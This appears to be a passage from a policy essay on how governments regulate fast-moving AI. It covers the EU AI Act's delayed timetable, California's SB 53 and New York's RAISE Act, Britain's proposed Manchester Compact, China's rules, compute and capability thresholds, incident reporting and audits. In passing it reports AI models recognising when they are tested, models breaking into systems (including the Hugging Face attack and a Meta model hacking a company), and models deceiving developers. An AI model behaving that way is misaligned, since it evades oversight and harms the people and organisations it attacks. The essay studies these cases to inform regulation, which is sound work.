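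Policymakers also face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", which arises when AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting can leave society exposed. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in capability could even make some harms impossible to prevent. Passing laws faster would not solve the dilemma, because legislators would still have to decide what the laws should say.

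*Social Control of Technological Risks* contends that history refutes the most pessimistic reading of these arguments. Rich democracies have controlled many new technologies well because the harms were familiar. A new factory process, for instance, still emits known chemicals. The risks of nuclear power and airliners were hard to calculate, but a fairly small number of skilled organisations ran the equipment, so engineers could build in backups and regulators could spread the lessons of each failure. Control has been harder when a technology's abilities are loosely defined and keep expanding, or when the danger depends on how people respond to it.

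The mole system looks like one of the easier cases, because doctors can recognize and count missed melanomas. A frontier model has nearly all the features that make risks hard to know, but it is easier to control than those features suggest, as long as few companies can train one and regulators know where those companies are. This advantage disappears when a developer publishes a model's weights.

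### The timetable of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is a good test of these explanations because it is broad and its history is well documented. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
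| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines for their developers |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement starts |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban applies, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or images of child abuse |
| December 2027 | Duties apply to listed high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications (originally August 2026) |
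| August 2028 | Duties apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The EU's AI Act took more than three years to pass, and part of the draft became outdated in that time. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, so after OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, the Parliament and the Council had to write rules for them. This is an example of the pacing problem within a single legislative procedure, although it also shows that a slow procedure gives lawmakers time to notice such a gap.

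The later delay, unlike the earlier one, happened because technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a technical standard the EU has officially recognised, can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. Without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the Act's general wording requires. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to produce the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and another in August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after the high-risk duties were originally due to apply. The rest were still in development.

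In mid-2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, partly because standards were missing and partly because national authorities were slow to be set up. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a delay doesn't reduce those demands. Nor does the delay help people who think the rules are right, since they must wait longer for them.

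The same amendment shows that the EU can move faster. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and by the following December it had postponed duties and put the ban on non-consensual sexual images into effect. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, this is the ninth practice the law prohibits. The harm was obvious and few people were willing to defend the products, neither of which is true of most high-risk AI.

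### What a 16-month delay amounts to

The duties for listed high-risk uses moved back 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR found they had been, they would double about 4.4 times over that delay, growing by a factor of about 22. They would grow less if the trend slowed.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in time horizon |
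|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| 4.2 months, from the best models of March 2025 and November 2026 | 3.8 | 14-fold |
| 6.4 months, METR's trend since 2019 | 2.5 | Nearly 6-fold |

On the fastest of these trends, the best public models would go from tasks of 27 hours in November 2026 to tasks of about 330 hours, or roughly eight working weeks, by the new deadline.

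These ratios measure speed rather than danger. The postponed duties cover programs that sort job applications, mark exams or decide who gets a loan, and these programs do not become proportionally more unfair as frontier models get better at programming. The number of people they wrongly turn down during the delay would be a better measure of its harm, but METR's chart does not show that number.

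Frontier models are still regulated in Europe despite the delay, because the chapter on general-purpose models has applied to their developers since August 2025. The mole system is a medical device, so it would probably fall in the group that now has until August 2028 to comply, but European medical device law already applies to it.

The calculation is more useful to the people writing the standards. By the time a committee's standard for testing the AI products of 2026 takes effect, many companies may be selling agents that do weeks of work unsupervised.

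### State laws in the United States

The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* notes. In *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, Bullis (2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of bills in both chambers, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow.

The federal government has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under such an agreement, a centre can find a fault in a model but cannot demand access to it or stop its release.

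State laws have filled part of the gap in oversight. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, disclose their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

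Neither law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. SB 53's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for using a banned practice. In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, a penalty that costs less than compliance doesn't secure compliance, so SB 53 probably relies more on publicity and the low cost of complying than on the fine.

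Opponents of the state laws have tried to stop them through legislation and an executive order. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed long freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade judges or Congress.

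The most detailed attempt to get Congress to preempt state AI laws came in June 2026, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of four leading developers twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

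Companies reasonably complain that they may have to follow up to 50 different state laws. But the two main state laws on frontier models are very similar, so the burden there is lighter than it sounds. A federal override would weaken oversight if it froze state laws and put nothing in their place, but one that required regular audits would demand more of developers than SB 53 does.

In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that Democratic control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027 could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

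### Britain, China and the United Nations

Britain has no general AI law. It has instead built up expertise in its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and advises ministers. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

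- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the latest Budget put £500 million towards testing frontier AI and protecting public services from cyberattacks.

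The compact is still a proposal. G20 agreements are not legally binding, and the group includes China and the United States, whose representative dismissed an "FDA for AI" at a G20 meeting. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. That order makes sense if companies would otherwise move abroad, but governments that do not want to agree could then delay Britain's own rules.

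China has moved fastest. Its cyberspace regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and a softened version took effect four months later. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public are responsible for what those services produce. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

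| Law | First draft | Takes effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, first bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 46 months |
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 months |

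The table makes California look slightly faster than it was, because Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill from the same senator in 2024, but the differences are too large for that to explain them. China's regulator could issue its rules without a vote in a legislature, and Chinese citizens have little power to challenge them. The rules also require content to follow the state's official values, so their speed is not evidence that they make AI more trustworthy. Other democracies could copy California's approach. It was quick because SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they do, so nobody had to write technical standards first.

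The United Nations has started with evidence rather than rules. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI over American objections. The panel is meant to summarise research for governments and cannot inspect companies. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report to risks at the frontier partly to complement the panel's work. Better summaries could ease the evidence dilemma, but it will be hard to cover models that are a few months old in a yearly report.

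### Duties that begin at a threshold

Existing laws that impose duties when a model reaches a threshold, rather than on a forecast date, mostly base the threshold on the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, so these thresholds are much easier to apply than a test of ability.

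Computing power is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) points to large recent gains from improving models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. The threshold also becomes less meaningful as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs ten times the threshold today could be matched by one below the threshold in about 3.3 years.

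A threshold based on capability avoids this. Companies already use such thresholds in their own safety plans, where they promise particular safeguards if a model can do particular dangerous things. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. A law could require the same caution when test results are unclear.

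Capability thresholds depend on tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A developer that runs its own tests has a reason not to test thoroughly, and one that judges its own results can leave the answer open, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack. A statutory threshold would need someone other than the developer to decide whether a model has crossed it.

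### Rules that an agency can update

A legislature can also set the aims of a law and let an agency change the details. The AI Act gives the Commission this power over the computing threshold and the list of high-risk uses. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months, and either can extend that period. California was more cautious with SB 53. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.

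Marchant lists related tools. A sunset clause makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it, a periodic review requires an agency to reexamine its rules, and a law based on principles leaves out details that would become outdated. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of expert opinion on European AI governance, describes the AI Act as an attempt at "future-proof" regulation.

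The EU AI Act also shows how flexible wording can go wrong. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. That phrase won't go out of date, but the maker of a system that checks moles for cancer can't tell from it whether catching 95% of melanomas is enough. The EU largely left that decision to standards bodies, which then missed their deadlines, so the delay moved from the legislature to the standards process.

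Agencies may not use their powers well. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi warned in 1982 that agencies would update old laws too rarely, see problems too narrowly and give in to the companies they regulate. He wanted judges to update the laws instead. Judges are harder to lobby, but they have to wait for someone to sue, and few know how to evaluate a frontier model. With sunset clauses, a good law can lapse because a divided legislature fails to agree on renewing it.

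### Disclosure and incident reports

Lawmakers can require disclosure without knowing which danger matters most, and incident reports then help them find out. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The AI Act also has reporting duties. A British bill would give essential services such as hospitals and water companies 24 hours to report a serious cyberattack.

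A short reporting deadline helps only after someone has noticed the incident. Anthropic took about three months to discover its models' first break-ins, so a 15-day deadline counted from discovery would have changed very little. To shorten that delay, a law would have to require developers to keep logs and search them regularly, which is close to what METR has asked for.

A reporting law can also miss incidents because its definitions are too narrow. SB 53's category for loss of control covers only cases in which someone dies or is injured, and nobody was injured at Hugging Face. The state could still have classified the attack under another category, which covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a greater risk of catastrophe, but a company's lawyers could dispute that. A broader definition would catch more incidents but might overwhelm a small agency with trivial reports.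 Aviation investigators can handle a large volume of reports partly because they have had decades to learn which small faults precede crashes.

### Regular inspection and international checks

Inspection lets outsiders see what developers fail to report, but the evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by invitation. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have required audits of leading developers twice a year, which is frequent by government standards. Even so, at the rate METR has measured, AI models' time horizons would roughly triple between audits.

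Choosing whom to inspect is also difficult. Tech Times names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face audits. Two months later, Meta, which is not on that list, disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. A list of firms goes out of date just as a list of tests does, so a definition that covers whichever developers are at the frontier would last longer. Inspectors who know a company well can also become too friendly with it, or there can be too few of them to check what they see, as in the FAA's office for Boeing.

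Checks between countries are the least developed of these designs. In principle, inspectors could track advanced chips and visit large data centres, then compare what they find with what each government has declared. No country has yet agreed to such a system for AI. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, says that bans have historically worked better than other international measures, but that negotiators first have to specify the harm they want to prevent. The review reports progress on keeping AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, where the harm is easy to specify. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree on a way to verify this, and it is hard to see how inspectors could check the software in another country's nuclear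 command system.

### Whether it is too early to regulate

The strongest objection to new rules follows from the evidence dilemma, because a government that doesn't know what will go wrong may regulate the wrong thing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* cites early attempts to regulate internet activity as examples of overreach. Bad rules are also hard to remove once companies have built products around them and hired compliance staff, so Collingridge's dilemma applies to regulation as well as to technology.

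In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding more evidence is not neutral. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s made the same demand to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues argue that governments that want evidence should start with rules that help produce it, and they set out 15 goals for such rules. They find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do much more.

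The argument for rules that gather evidence does not depend on the comparison with tobacco, which is imperfect. By the mid-1960s, scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas there is little direct evidence for some of the worst dangers of AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a finding about fisheries that supports the argument. When nobody knows how many fish a fleet can safely catch, political pressure pushes the estimate upwards, so the fleet catches too many. A similar pressure exists when nobody knows how dangerous a profitable AI model is.

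*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* recommends acting on the best evidence available, stating what is uncertain, monitoring the results and revising the rules. This is sensible but depends on governments actually revising the rules, which the history of the AI Act's standards gives some reason to doubt. Kapoor and colleagues consider measures that help society withstand attacks to be neglected. Such measures need less foresight; good backups, for example, make a hospital safer whether the hacker is a person or an AI.

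### Who bears the cost

Compliance takes a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, cites a European Commission estimate that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A start-up with one such system and €500,000 in annual revenue would spend about 5% to 8% of that revenue. A company with ten such systems and €1 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% to 0.04%. Rules like these could drive small competitors out of the market even if nobody intended it.

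Lawmakers have responded by easing the rules for small companies. The Digital Omnibus simplifies some duties for smaller organisations, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. This approach suits frontier models, which only rich companies can train. It suits the mole system less well, since a missed melanoma is as dangerous when a five-person company made the software. A government that wants both safety and competition could instead pay to test small companies' products, in line with the subsidies that Alalawi and colleagues suggest.

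Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. They can afford to send engineers to standards committees for years, and regulators depend on them for information. This risk of capture is a reason to publish who wrote a standard, to pay independent experts and consumer groups to take part, and to limit how soon officials can take jobs with the companies they regulated. It does not by itself justify leaving an industry unregulated, because companies can also profit from having no rules, as tobacco companies did.

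### Competition between countries

Many American politicians fear that rules would slow their companies down while China's continue at full speed. European governments worry about falling further behind both countries. The fear is reasonable when a rule delays development itself, because the leading developers are so closely matched that a long compulsory pause in one country could cause its companies to fall behind.

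Most existing laws impose requirements, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident, that take staff time but do not hold up training. China has regulated chatbots since 2023 and its developers have remained competitive, which is evidence against the claim that any regulation means losing the AI race. The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it doesn't put European developers at a disadvantage in their home market. It may still disadvantage them elsewhere if they have to design their products around rules that their rivals can ignore.

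Competition is a more serious obstacle to the stricter measures, such as making companies wait for a regulator's approval. A government that adopted them alone would bear the whole burden but get only part of the benefit, because a dangerous model trained abroad could still harm its citizens. Those measures would first require something like the Manchester Compact and a way to check that others were complying with it.

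### Whether governments know enough

How well a law works depends on the officials who apply it. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, but Britain's institute shows that they can still build a capable team. Its staff have tested unreleased models and reported Mythos 5's misconduct. Burnham has offered the institute's help to other countries, which might suit states that could not hire such a team themselves.

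Hiring can't solve the whole problem, however, because the companies' own experts lack some of the knowledge a regulator would need. The institute's leaders wrote to Burnham on 29 November that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe.

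If the institute is right, no developer could meet a law that required proof of a frontier model's safety before release. A regulator would have to either block every such model or accept weaker evidence, such as good test results and a plan for when something goes wrong. California and New York have avoided that choice by asking developers to describe their precautions, without setting a level of safety they must achieve.
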